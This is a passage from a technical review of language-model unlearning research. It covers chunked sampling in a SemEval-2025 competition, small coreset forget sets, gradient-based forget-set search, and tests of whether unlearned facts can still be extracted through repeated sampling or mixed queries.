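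Forgetting 32 passages at once did little harm to the two larger models. With 128 at once, average accuracy on nine language benchmarks fell from 49.8% to 44.1% for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 52.3% to 44.4% for the one with 2.7 billion. The drop depended heavily on which passages the model had to forget. For the largest model, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points in three of the five random draws, and by about 14 and 18 points in the other two.

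Jang and colleagues then split the 128 passages into four chunks of 32 and unlearned each chunk until it reached the stopping threshold. The model forgot the same passages as before, but its accuracy hardly dropped.

They don't explain why, but some of the stability may come from being able to stop sooner. The later chunks needed only one or two epochs, while a single group of 32 took the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14 epochs on average. Forgetting the first chunk had evidently made the rest much easier to forget, possibly, as they suggest, because the passages resembled each other. If the first chunk also took 14 epochs, the model saw each passage about five times on average, compared with seven times when it forgot all 128 together. With facts about 20 unrelated people, forgetting the first chunk might not help as much with the later ones.

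The chunked runs also used smaller batches than the others (32 instead of 128) because Jang and colleagues put all the passages being forgotten into one batch.

### One chunk of the winning system

Premptis and colleagues took up the idea for SemEval-2025 Task 4, the unlearning competition, and combined it with retain data and the GD loss. Their training split had 1,112 forget examples and 1,136 retain examples. In the version they submitted, a chunk has 32 forget examples and each of these comes with seven retain examples:

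1. Take the first 32 forget examples, f1 to f32, and the first 224 retain examples, r1 to r224.
2. Place r1 to r7 after f1, r8 to r14 after f2, and so on.
3. Update the model after every eight examples. Each update then uses one forget example and the seven retain examples that follow it, and an epoch takes 32 updates.
4. Run five epochs, or 160 updates.
5. Keep the changed model, restart the trainer with the original learning rate, and continue with f33 and r225.

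The sixth chunk reaches the end of the retain list and goes back to r1. On this split, the whole run takes 35 chunks and 5,560 updates. It uses each forget example five times and each retain example about 34 times. Cyclic sampling in the 2025 comparison instead used forget examples far more often than retain examples.

The restart matters because the default schedule, which Premptis and colleagues used, lowers the learning rate steadily toward zero. With a single schedule for the whole run, the last chunks would get much smaller updates than the first.

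The number seven comes partly from the hardware. The competition ran on eight GPUs, and Premptis and colleagues gave each GPU one example so that every update would target a single forget example. The ratio may also change the weight of the retain loss. Their written algorithm averages the forget and retain losses separately and weights the two averages equally. But distributed training normally averages the gradients from all the GPUs, which would give the retain data seven times the weight of the forget data.

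### The competition's score

Ramakrishna and colleagues, who organized the competition, ran each team's code on private data and scored the resulting model as

$$\text{Final score}=\frac{A+M+U}{3}$$

The task aggregate $A$ is the harmonic mean of twelve scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each of the three kinds of document, in both the forget and retain sets, the organizers used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the model's completion of a passage matched the original, and they measured how many questions it answered exactly. They subtracted the forget scores from 1 so that higher was always better.

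$M$ comes from a membership-inference attack, which uses the model's loss to guess whether a text was in its training data:

$$M=1-2\,\lvert\text{AUC}-0.5\rvert$$

Here AUC is the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen forgotten biography as more likely to be training data than a similar biography the model was never trained on. At 0.5 the attack does no better than chance. A higher value suggests too little forgetting, and a lower one suggests too much, because the forgotten biographies then look less like training data than new ones do.

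$U$ is accuracy on MMLU. The organizers disqualified entries for the larger model, which has seven billion parameters, if $U$ fell below 0.371, three-quarters of its value before unlearning. The results for that model include three of the organizers' own baselines:

| | Final score | A | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premptis and colleagues | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| Runner-up | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
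| Disqualified team | 0.711 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 |
| GD | 0.243 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 |
| NPO | 0.188 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 |

The winner beat the runner-up only on membership inference and did worse on both other parts of the score. The cutoff also determined who won, because it disqualified the team with the highest final score. Without a cutoff, a ruined model can score well. Gradient ascent scored 0.394, above the fourth-place team's 0.376, despite a task aggregate of zero and MMLU accuracy close to guessing.

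The GD baseline used the same loss as the winning system but didn't use chunks. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of chunking, because the organizers ran every baseline with the same fixed settings, while Premptis and colleagues tuned their system extensively.

A perfect task aggregate isn't the right target either. Premptis and colleagues approximated the retrained model by training the base model on the retain data alone, and the resulting model scored 0.844 on $A$ and 0.898 on $M$. It had never seen the forgotten biographies of invented people, yet its completions had a ROUGE-L of 0.59 because all these biographies follow the same format. It could also predict email addresses, which always consist of the person's name followed by the same domain.

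### Four, five or seven epochs per chunk

The system is very sensitive to the length of training. These results are averages over three runs on the training split, with chunks of 32 and seven retain examples per forget example:

| Epochs per chunk | A | M | U | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.119 | 0.453 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.413 | 0.721 |
| 7 | 0.944 | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.653 |

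With four epochs, the AUC was 0.94, so the attack could still recognize most of the forgotten texts. The AUC dropped to 0.29 with seven epochs. Showing each forget example five times instead of four raised the final score by 0.25. The task aggregate kept rising up to seven epochs, so anyone tuning on that measure alone would have trained for too long.

Stopping training on each chunk once its scores reach a threshold, as Jang and colleagues did, would remove the need to choose a number of epochs. Premptis and colleagues considered this but found it impractical, because the competition allowed one hour and generating the text needed to compute the scores is slow.

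They also compared no chunking with chunks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 forget examples. On the training split, chunks of 32 worked best, and chunking prevented the collapse they saw when training on everything at once. Smaller chunks worked better on the smaller validation split, so 32 is not a general recommendation.

The paper does not report whether the number of epochs per chunk stayed the same in this test. If it did, all the runs used every forget example equally often and made about the same number of updates, so they differed only in the order of the examples and the number of restarts. The result would then be fairly good evidence that order matters.

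### Collapse and weak forgetting at the same ratio

Premptis and colleagues warn that using one retain example per forget example, or close to it, can make the model collapse. Bushipaka and colleagues found that one-to-one sampling barely changes the model. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the warning is about the mix within an update, which is equal under all four schemes in the 2025 comparison. The warning therefore also applies to cyclic sampling, which badly damaged test utility when combined with GD and the direct-neighbor pool.

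The amount of training also differs. Premptis and colleagues report a series of runs on their validation split, which has 254 forget examples. The number of updates is an estimate from the sizes of the sets:

| Chunk size | Retain examples per forget example | Batch size | Epochs per chunk | Updates (approx.) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chunks | 1 | 16 | 5 | 160 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 96 | 0.23 |
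| 32 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 192 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 256 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 3 | 16 | 5 | 320 | 0 |
| 32 | 3 | 32 | 3 | 96 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 381 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 762 | 0.90 |

At a ratio of one, the unchunked run collapsed, and the model could no longer answer any question exactly, even about the retain data. The run with chunks of 32 had the same ratio but produced too little forgetting. Its model still answered between 57% and 91% of the forget questions, depending on the kind of document. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. Chunking may not be what prevented the collapse, because the unchunked run also had more epochs and a slightly higher learning rate. One-to-one sampling in the 2025 comparison made fewer updates than either of these runs, so its weak forgetting is unsurprising.

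The table supports a higher ratio less strongly than Premptis and colleagues suggest. With a batch size of 16 and three epochs, increasing the retain examples per forget example from one to three raised the task aggregate from 0.23 to 0.48, but it also doubled the number of updates. With a batch size of 8, going from three to seven lowered the aggregate slightly. Five epochs still caused collapse at a ratio of three retain examples to one forget example.

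Batch size made a much larger difference. With three retain examples and three epochs, reducing it from 32 to 8 raised the aggregate from 0.45 to 0.93, with no other reported setting changed. The model saw each example equally often in both runs, but the smaller batches produced four times as many updates. This is the clearest sign so far that the number of updates can matter more than the number of forget presentations. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the number of updates doesn't explain everything, since the run that collapsed at 320 updates had fewer updates than the best run.

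Premptis and colleagues also tried updating the model after every example, which was too slow for the competition. They used chunks of 32, three retain examples per forget example and three epochs. On the training split, the task aggregate was 0.89 and $M$ was 0.67, while MMLU accuracy rose from 0.495 to 0.519. The model also wrote more coherently, mostly avoiding the endless repetitions of "10" that the submitted version often produced, even when completing retain texts.

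In that run, forget and retain examples never shared an update, so good results don't require pairing them in the same batch. Training on a few retain examples soon after each forget example may be enough. Jang and colleagues found that batches smaller than the number of passages being forgotten reduced general ability, but they had no retain data to restore it between updates.

### Whether later chunks undo earlier ones

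Once the first chunk is finished, training never returns to its forget examples. The submitted system would then train on the other chunks and their retain examples for another 5,400 updates on the training split, which might bring back some of the forgotten knowledge.

An alternative that Premptis and colleagues tried shows that this can happen. It separates forgetting from retention:

1. Run gradient ascent on one chunk of forget examples.
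2. After every chunk, or every few chunks, train normally on a random fraction of the retain set.
3. Continue until no chunks remain, with an optional final round on the whole retain set.

The model tended to collapse without frequent retain phases, but when they were frequent it also recovered the forgotten data. In the three runs for which Premptis and colleagues list final scores, the model answered every retain question correctly but also answered 84% to 100% of the forget questions exactly. Training on retain data lowered the loss on forget data too, and they suspect that it pulled the model back toward its original parameters.

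Their main system doesn't seem to have this problem. Its forget scores were close to zero on all three kinds of document at the end of training. These scores are averages over all the chunks, so the scores for the first chunks are unlikely to have risen much. The scores may be low partly because the model often answered with nonsense, which would hide any knowledge that returned. Jang and colleagues measured each chunk separately and found that forgotten chunks stayed forgotten, but they used only four chunks of similar texts and never trained on retain data.

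### Requests that arrive over time

With chunked sampling, the developer has all the forget data in advance and can choose the order and size of the chunks. But deletion requests normally arrive one after another, and the model has to stay useful after each. *CURaTE* studies this as continual unlearning, in which the forget set at each stage contains the new requests and all earlier ones. One of its tests covers 30 real people, with three new deletion requests at each of ten stages.

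The paper's main concern is that every change to the model's parameters reduces its general ability and that these losses add up. Premptis and colleagues' results suggest a moderate loss over 35 chunks, with MMLU accuracy falling from 0.495 to between 0.41 and 0.45 in the LoRA runs. Two 2025 methods are designed to limit such losses. O3 trains a small added module for forgetting and uses a detector to set how strongly the module applies to each prompt. UniErase teaches the model a special token that triggers a refusal, then edits the model's parameters so that questions about forgotten data produce this token.

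*CURaTE* doesn't change the model's parameters. It stores a numerical representation of each unlearning request and refuses any prompt that is similar enough to one of them. A new request can't undo an old one, because both stay in the store. But the model still has the knowledge, and anyone able to run it without the filter could extract it. The approach therefore avoids the question of whether further training restores forgotten facts, which remains open for methods that do change the parameters.

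### Chunks made of people

Chunked and modular sampling could be combined by making each person a chunk and using only that person's retain examples, though nobody seems to have tested this yet. In the earlier toy case, the first chunk would contain a1 followed by A1, A2 and A3, and a2 followed by A4, A5 and A6. The second would contain b1, b2 and b3, each followed by one of B's retain examples. Modular sampling without shuffling would also process A before B, but it would return to A in every epoch, while chunked sampling would complete all of A's epochs before starting B.

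Fixed-size chunks can split the examples about one person. Each invented person in the competition data has six examples: one biography and five questions. If the list is sorted by person, a chunk of 32 covers five people and a third of the examples about a sixth. The model could then finish training on that person's birth date before it starts on their phone number and home address.

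## Which forget examples are sampled, and which resist forgetting

The schemes described so far use every forget example about equally often, except for modular sampling, where the amount of retain data sets the frequencies. There is evidence that unlearning doesn't require all the forget examples and that some are harder to forget than others, which weakens the case for using them equally.

### Thirty articles instead of 600

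Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how small a forget set can be. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They used the MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, and unlearned with RMU and NPO on the full forget sets and on random subsets. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions, and its usual forget set has 600 articles for each subject.

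The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions that Zephyr 7B answered wrongly, followed by its accuracy on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 75% wrong answers.

| Forget articles | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 35.4 / 58.5 | 35.4 / 58.5 | 55.5 / 58.5 | 55.5 / 58.5 |
| 30 (5%) | 72.0 / 56.7 | 72.5 / 54.1 | 73.3 / 57.9 | 67.2 / 57.2 |
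| 60 (10%) | 72.4 / 56.7 | 74.5 / 50.7 | 74.0 / 58.0 | 68.2 / 56.9 |
| 600 (100%) | 69.5 / 57.5 | 74.1 / 52.2 | 73.6 / 57.9 | 68.2 / 56.8 |

Thirty articles worked about as well as 600. With RMU even six were enough, although the model then needed more than 70 epochs.

Pal and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant by using proportionally more epochs for the smaller forget sets. With RMU, the model trained once on each of 600 articles or 20 times on each of 30, for a total of 600 presentations either way. On WMDP, then, the number of presentations per example is a poor predictor of forgetting. One presentation of an article was enough when the model also trained on 599 others about the same subject.

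The result is less clear on MUSE's news articles. With NPO and a random tenth of the forget set, the model's word-for-word recall fell from 58.3 to 20.5, close to the 20.8 of a model retrained without the articles. But the benchmark's measure of privacy leakage, which should be near zero, stayed at about −99, so a membership-inference attack could still recognize the articles as training data. The full set gave a leakage score of 107, an error in the other direction. Here, though, the full set apparently got ten epochs and the subset only five, so the subset run involved a twentieth as many presentations of forget examples. Its poor leakage score may therefore come from too little training rather than from the articles left out of the subset.

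### Why a small subset can be enough

Pal and colleagues suspected that a few words caused most of the unlearning. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the biology-related words in a subset, deleted everything else, and unlearned on the remaining keyword strings for 300 epochs. This produced most, but not all, of the effect.

In the sample outputs, the models unlearned on the full set, the subset and the keywords all produced gibberish when given the start of a passage about bacteria. A few examples are probably enough to teach a model to respond this way to biological vocabulary, since the same vocabulary runs through all the articles. That would be a cruder change than losing the facts in 600 articles.

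They also suspect that the articles overlap heavily, and expect the effect to shrink if forget examples were independent of each other. Facts about people are much closer to being independent. Five percent of the 98 forget examples in the 2025 comparison is about five questions, roughly the number the dataset has for one person. Training the model to forget Benedetto Varchi's birthplace isn't particularly likely to make it forget Ted Kooser's. It might learn to refuse all questions about writers, but then it would refuse questions about the neighbors too.

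Using fewer examples may also make forgetting less durable. After NPO unlearning on biology, a little fine-tuning on math word problems brought the knowledge back faster and further in the subset models than in the full-set model. Pal and colleagues did not find this in every setting, and adversarial prompts recovered about as much from the subset models as from the full-set model.

### Finding the forget set from one bad answer

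So far someone has always supplied the forget set. In practice a developer may have only an unwanted output and a huge training corpus. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, propose a search method for this situation called RASLIK. It uses gradients to find both sets:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on the unwanted output, and on every training example.
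2. Compress each gradient into a short list of numbers, or sketch. Each number is the inner product of the gradient with a random vector of ones and minus ones. Put the numbers in a fixed shuffled order and scale the list to length 1.
3. Score each training example by the inner product of its sketch with that of the unwanted output. This approximates the cosine between the two gradients. If there are several unwanted outputs, average the scores.
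4. Put the highest-scoring examples in the forget set and the lowest-scoring ones in the retain set.

The sketches had 65,536 numbers, compared with 2.6 million in the full gradients of the smaller model. Searching 52,000 examples took 42 seconds per query instead of 6,480. Keyword search took 8 seconds.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B, on ordinary instructions mixed with material to forget. In one dataset, the word "Howdy!" triggers science-fiction answers. Another contains questions about an invented world, and a third contains TOFU's authors. They compared RASLIK with a random forget set and with "oracle" sampling, which draws the forget set from examples that carry the true label. The table gives results for GD, with word overlap on the forget target first (lower is better) and on unrelated questions second (higher is better):

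| Data and model | Random | True labels | RASLIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howdy, OLMo | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.56 |
| Howdy, Pythia | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Invented world, OLMo | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| Invented world, Pythia | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.48 |
| TOFU, OLMo | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.78 |
| TOFU, Pythia | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.47 |

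Liu and colleagues write that RASLIK outperforms even oracle sampling. In four of twelve results (these six and six more with another retain loss), RASLIK did better on both scores. In the other eight, it did better on one score and worse on the other. Matching oracle sampling without having the true labels is still a useful result. But several of these models were badly damaged whichever examples they trained on. On the invented world, OLMo lost about as much with a random forget set as with the correct one.

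Liu and colleagues argue that some randomness helps, which would explain how a search could beat the true labels. They replaced part of the oracle forget set with random examples unrelated to the target. With half of it replaced, Pythia under GD scored 0.079 and 0.149, against 0.084 and 0.147 for the pure oracle set. Those differences are too small to mean much, because the oracle scored 0.103 and 0.207 in the main experiment with the same model, data and loss. Repeating the run changed the scores far more than the added noise did. A simpler reading is that half the target examples were enough, as in the coreset experiments.

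RASLIK's retain set also differs from the neighbor sets described earlier because the gradients of its examples point away from the gradient of the unwanted output. Ordinary training on these examples therefore tends to make that output less likely. This removes the conflict between forgetting and retention, but by leaving out the examples most similar to the target. Someone using RASLIK to remove Varchi's birthplace might get retain data that does little to protect the model's knowledge of Florence. The experiments don't test this, because their retention questions are unrelated to the target.

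### Equal presentations, unequal forgetting

A model does not forget every example in the forget set equally, even when each is presented the same number of times. Ted Kooser and Ann Brashares, whom the model had memorized unusually well, were among the hardest to forget in the 2025 comparison. After one-to-one sampling, average agreement with the correct answers was still above 0.90 for these two, compared with 0.70 for all 20 people before unlearning.

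Part of the reason lies in the loss. A model computes the probability $q$ of a token from a score for each possible token, and the slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the correct token's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q)}{\partial\,\text{score}} = q-1$$

Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score with a force proportional to $1-q$, which is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. A well-memorized answer barely moves at first, and the examples that the model has already begun to forget dominate the batch. NPO's weight shrinks as an example is forgotten, which later leaves a larger share of each update for the answers that resist forgetting. GD lacks this correction. This is only part of the explanation, because the effect on the parameters also depends on the rest of the network.

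An average score can hide people whose data resists forgetting. If 18 people had an FE of 0.85 and two had an FE of 0.55, the average would be 0.82, the same as modular sampling achieved with DPO. Groups that supply little of the forget data are the easiest to overlook because their scores hardly affect the average. Since each person has a right to deletion, there is a case for reporting the worst scores as well as the average.

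### Popular and rare facts

A subject's fame might predict which facts about it resist forgetting. To test this, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built the UNLamb benchmark in *The Silence of the Facts*. It has 11,600 short-answer questions, ranked by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The least viewed 10% form a rare forget set, and the most viewed 10% form a popular one. Most of the rest serves as retain data.

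Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.54 in word overlap on popular facts and 0.05 on rare ones, using slightly larger sets of 15%. Borisiuk and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on all the facts, after which it knew nearly all of both kinds, and unlearned one set at a time for two epochs. These are the word-overlap scores on the forget set and the retain set:

| Method | Rare: forget / retain | Popular: forget / retain |
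|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.19 / 0.41 |
| GD | 0.85 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.60 |

The paper concludes that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them is more likely to cause widespread damage. The table only partly supports this. Popular facts did resist GD and RMU, but gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, and did more damage in the process. More forgetting usually brings more damage, so a fair comparison would hold the amount of forgetting constant.

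The runs with 15% of the facts allow a slightly closer comparison of popular and rare facts. At a low learning rate, gradient ascent reduced the score on popular facts to 0.50 and left the retain score at 0.84. The nearest result for rare facts is GD at a higher learning rate, which scored 0.45 on the forget set and 0.73 on the retain set. These results don't suggest that removing popular facts lowers the retain score more, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two runs used different losses. All the experiments used a single random seed.

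Gemma 7B fits the conclusion better. With 10% of the facts, gradient ascent lowered its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. GD and NPO showed the same contrast. However, Gemma had learned the rare facts much less well during fine-tuning, so it had less to forget. How firmly a model has memorized a fact may matter more than how popular the fact is.

Memorization doesn't fully explain which facts resist forgetting. A fully memorized answer should be forgotten slowly under gradient ascent, yet Llama forgot the popular facts fastest. Updates on some popular facts may also weaken others, for example because their subjects are similar, but Borisiuk and colleagues did not test this.

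### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Any difference between the rare and popular facts could also come from when Llama learned them. It learned the rare facts almost entirely during fine-tuning, but already knew about half of the popular ones from pretraining.

Unlearning does seem to depend on whether a model learned the facts in pretraining or in fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a second benchmark, DUAL. It has 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and rates their popularity by the number of Wikipedia links and by a language model's judgment. The paper compares unlearning in pretrained models with unlearning in models first fine-tuned on the forget data. Fine-tuning first made forgetting smoother and tuning more stable, and retention was 10% to 50% higher. Unlearning directly from pretrained models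 remained unstable, and the models tended either to relearn the facts or to lose much of their other knowledge.

Most of the sampling evidence comes from the easier case, in which the model learned the forget examples through fine-tuning. Bushipaka and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the forget answers for ten epochs before unlearning, and experiments on TOFU and the tests of RASLIK also start with fine-tuning. A real deletion request usually concerns something the model learned in pretraining, perhaps from many differently worded documents. If DUAL's finding carries over, a developer handling such a request should expect worse FE and MU-T scores than those in the 2025 comparison.

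The schemes might also rank differently. Under cyclic sampling, showing a question 73 times may be enough to reverse ten recent epochs of training on it, but too few to remove a fact the model learned in pretraining. More repetition could also make the less stable pretrained model collapse sooner. Running the schemes on the same people with and without the initial fine-tuning would show whether cyclic and modular sampling keep their advantage.

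### Sampling the hard examples more often

If some forget examples need more training than others, a sampler could use those examples more often. In the 2025 comparison, cyclic sampling used every forget example about 73 times. The same budget would allow using half of them 30 times each and the other half 117 times each. Easy examples would get less unnecessary training, and harder ones, like the facts about Kooser, would get more training.

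Two approaches from outside language modeling use difficulty in this way. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) introduces RUM, which groups forget examples by scores such as how well the model has memorized them, then unlearns the groups in sequence with a procedure suited to each. Pal and colleagues note that the experiments covered only image classification. *FaLW* (2026), also formulated for classifiers, adjusts the loss instead of the sampling. It compares the model's confidence on a forget example with its confidence on unseen examples of the same class, and weakens the unlearning as the two become similar.

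Pal and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Barbulescu and Triantafillou that also applies difficulty-based sampling to language models, making a new selection of the most memorized forget examples in each epoch. Nobody seems to have compared this method with cyclic or modular sampling at an equal number of updates, so it isn't known whether it would do better on the people in the 2025 data.

In a simpler test within the coreset experiments, Pal and colleagues compared random subsets with the articles that the model seemed to have memorized best, judged by the probability it gave to their least likely tokens. When the subset was 5% of the forget set, choosing the best-memorized articles produced less forgetting than random choice in three of the four combinations of method and subject, and more in the fourth. The largest gap was 2.6 points, and random draws varied with a standard deviation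 of 1.8. Choosing articles by gradient size or typicality also brought no reliable gain. These results are weak evidence against difficulty-based sampling of facts about people, because the articles were largely interchangeable and the subset stayed the same throughout training.

Favoring hard examples may also do more damage. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, define the hardness of an unlearning task as the inner product of the ordinary loss gradients on the forget data and the retain data. They look for a small update that raises the forget loss by a required amount at the least cost to the retain data, and prove that, for gradients of fixed length, this cost never falls as hardness rises. Let $s$ be the required amount as a share of the most that one update of the permitted size could achieve. To a first approximation, harm to the retain data is then unavoidable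 when the cosine between the gradients exceeds

$$\sqrt{1-s^2}$$

The limit is 0.44 for $s$ = 0.9 and 0.87 for $s$ = 0.5. A lower $s$ requires less of each update and so leaves more room to protect the retain data. A sampler that fills batches with the hardest examples would therefore work better with smaller updates than with larger ones. Chen and colleagues use their measure to change the updates, not to choose the examples.

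Difficulty also depends on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah (2025) measured how closely facts are tied to the rest of a model's knowledge and whether they leak after unlearning. With a method first developed to make a model forget Harry Potter, closely tied facts were more likely to leak, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.33. With gradient ascent and a retain loss that keeps outputs close to the original, they were less likely to leak, with correlations from −0.14 to −0.25. These correlations are weak, but their opposite signs mean that a list of hard examples made for one method could include the wrong ones for another. Measuring each example's answer probability during the run would avoid that problem but requires an extra pass over the forget set each time.

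## Whether a forgetting score shows that the knowledge is gone

FE rises whenever a model's output moves away from the correct answer, whatever replaces it. A model that replies with a row of commas when asked where Benedetto Varchi was born can score close to 1, because it gives the correct answer a tiny probability and writes nothing that shares words with it or relates to it. A model retrained without the data on Varchi would probably name some Italian city in a well-formed sentence, and so score lower than the broken model.

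### Removal, suppression and collapse

Some of the GD runs in the 2025 comparison come close to this extreme. Perplexity on the forget set rose from about 39 to about $10^{86}$ under cyclic sampling and $10^{90}$ under modular sampling. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, so picking every token at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000. GD made at least some parts of the true answers far less likely than random guessing would, so it did not return the model to ignorance about these people. A few extreme answers could account for much of these figures, however.

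DPO gets a high FE differently, by training the model to answer "I don't know". That answer doesn't show whether the model could still produce the true one.

Three outcomes can thus lead to the same FE. Removal means the model behaves as if it had never trained on the data, even when someone tries hard to extract it. Suppression means the model doesn't give the answer in ordinary use, but someone could still recover it from the model. Collapse means the model can no longer answer sensibly, at least on the forgotten topic. Suppression and collapse can occur together, since a model that writes gibberish may still store the answer. MU-T detects collapse only if the damage to the model affects its answers to the test questions, and it can't detect suppression at all.

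Researchers have developed stronger tests to distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. Bushipaka and colleagues report none of the tests described below for any of their four sampling schemes, so it is unknown whether modular sampling's FE of 0.82 with DPO reflects more removal or only more suppression.

### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample instead, so the same question can get different answers. Temperature and top-p control how much the answers vary. A higher temperature evens out the token probabilities, and top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.

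Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when someone asks repeatedly. They score each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak), and define

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

where $S_1$ to $S_k$ are the scores of $k$ independently sampled answers to one question. If every answer is either a leak or not, and each leaks with probability $p$, this becomes $1-(1-p)^k$. A 5% chance per answer then gives a 64% chance of at least one leak in 20 answers, and more than 99% in 128.

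In practice, the estimate uses 200 sampled answers per question and averages over all possible groups of $k$, which makes it steadier than an estimate from a single group. If 10 of the 200 answers leak, the estimated chance that at least one of 20 answers leaks is 0.66.

An average over single answers can miss this risk. Suppose 5% of all sampled answers leak. If the leaks are spread evenly over the questions, leak@20 is 0.64, but if they all come from 5% of the questions, it is only 0.05. For NPO on TOFU, the average leak rate was similar under greedy decoding (19.0% of the 400 forget questions) and sampling (20.5%), even though sampling leaked answers that greedy decoding did not. Questions that did not leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in 62.4%.

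On TOFU, leakage generally rose with the number of answers, and top-p mattered more than temperature. Leakage stayed almost flat with top-p at 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but rose with top-p at 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. In one example, the NPO model had to name an invented author born in Tel Aviv. At the lower top-p, the worst of 128 answers was "Amos Golan", the same wrong name the retrained model gave. At the higher top-p, the NPO model produced the correct name, Moshe Ben-David.

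Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to recovering an unlearned answer is its first revealing token. On MUSE's news articles, once sampling happened to produce that token, the model completed the rest of the answer with high confidence. Unlearning had made the start of the answer unlikely but left much of the model's ability to complete it intact.

Every method tested on MUSE leaked more as the number of samples grew, but so did the retrained model. When asked which number would replace 666 on the bus route to the Polish town of Hel, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 samples, although it had never trained on the article. A lucky guess is likely in that many attempts. Rising leakage is therefore evidence of remaining knowledge only where it exceeds the retrained model's leakage at the same number of samples.

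The average leak rates on TOFU show how narrow that margin can be:

| Model | Greedy decoding (%) | Sampled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| Retrained | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| GD | 29.5 | 26.1 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.5 |

A language-inference model classified each reply by whether it implied the true answer. By this measure, even the model trained on the answers gave them only about a third of the time. With sampling, the gap between that model and one that never saw the answers is only 14 points.

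Repeated sampling also can't distinguish a model that has lost specific knowledge from one that can no longer answer questions properly. On the biology questions of WMDP, the model unlearned with RMU leaked more with more samples, but the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing, regardless of the number of samples. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% before unlearning. When it had to answer freely, it often wrote gibberish, which passed the leak test, but it also failed to answer a harmless question about peanuts.

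Another weakness of the multiple-choice version is that a model picking one of four options at random each time has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts. The free-form answers are better evidence that RMU leaks, because guessing helps much less there.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also use leaks to choose new forget examples. Their method, RULE, has these steps:

1. Unlearn normally for five epochs.
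2. Pick half the questions at random and sample 20 answers to each.
3. Add the answers that reveal the forgotten facts to the forget set, and correct answers to retain questions to the retain set.
4. Train for another five epochs, then repeat from step 2 until there have been three rounds.

With GD as the loss, RULE had a leak@128 of 0.004 on TOFU. PMC, another method that trains on the model's own answers, had a leak@128 of 0.149. Both are below the retrained model's 0.168 for a single sampled answer, so neither result resembles that of a model that was never trained on TOFU's fictional authors. RULE also selects its examples with the same language-inference check that later scores it, which may make its result look better than it is. Still, the result points to a gap in all four schemes of the 2025 comparison, which repeat fixed answers even though a model may leak the same fact in words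 that never appear in the forget set.

### Two questions in one prompt

A mixed query puts a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt, such as "Where was Benedetto Varchi born, and where is the Eiffel Tower?" If unlearning removed only the fact about Varchi, the model should still be able to say where the Eiffel Tower is.

The test comes from *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, which Thaker, Hu and colleagues released in October 2024 and published at a machine-learning security conference in 2025. Bushipaka and colleagues report that models in this test either refused both questions or answered both correctly. If a model answered both, it still held the fact about Varchi, and an unfamiliar prompt was enough to retrieve it. Refusing both means that forgetting has spread to harmless questions in the same prompt, much as hazardous prefixes lowered MMLU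 scores in the tests of RA².

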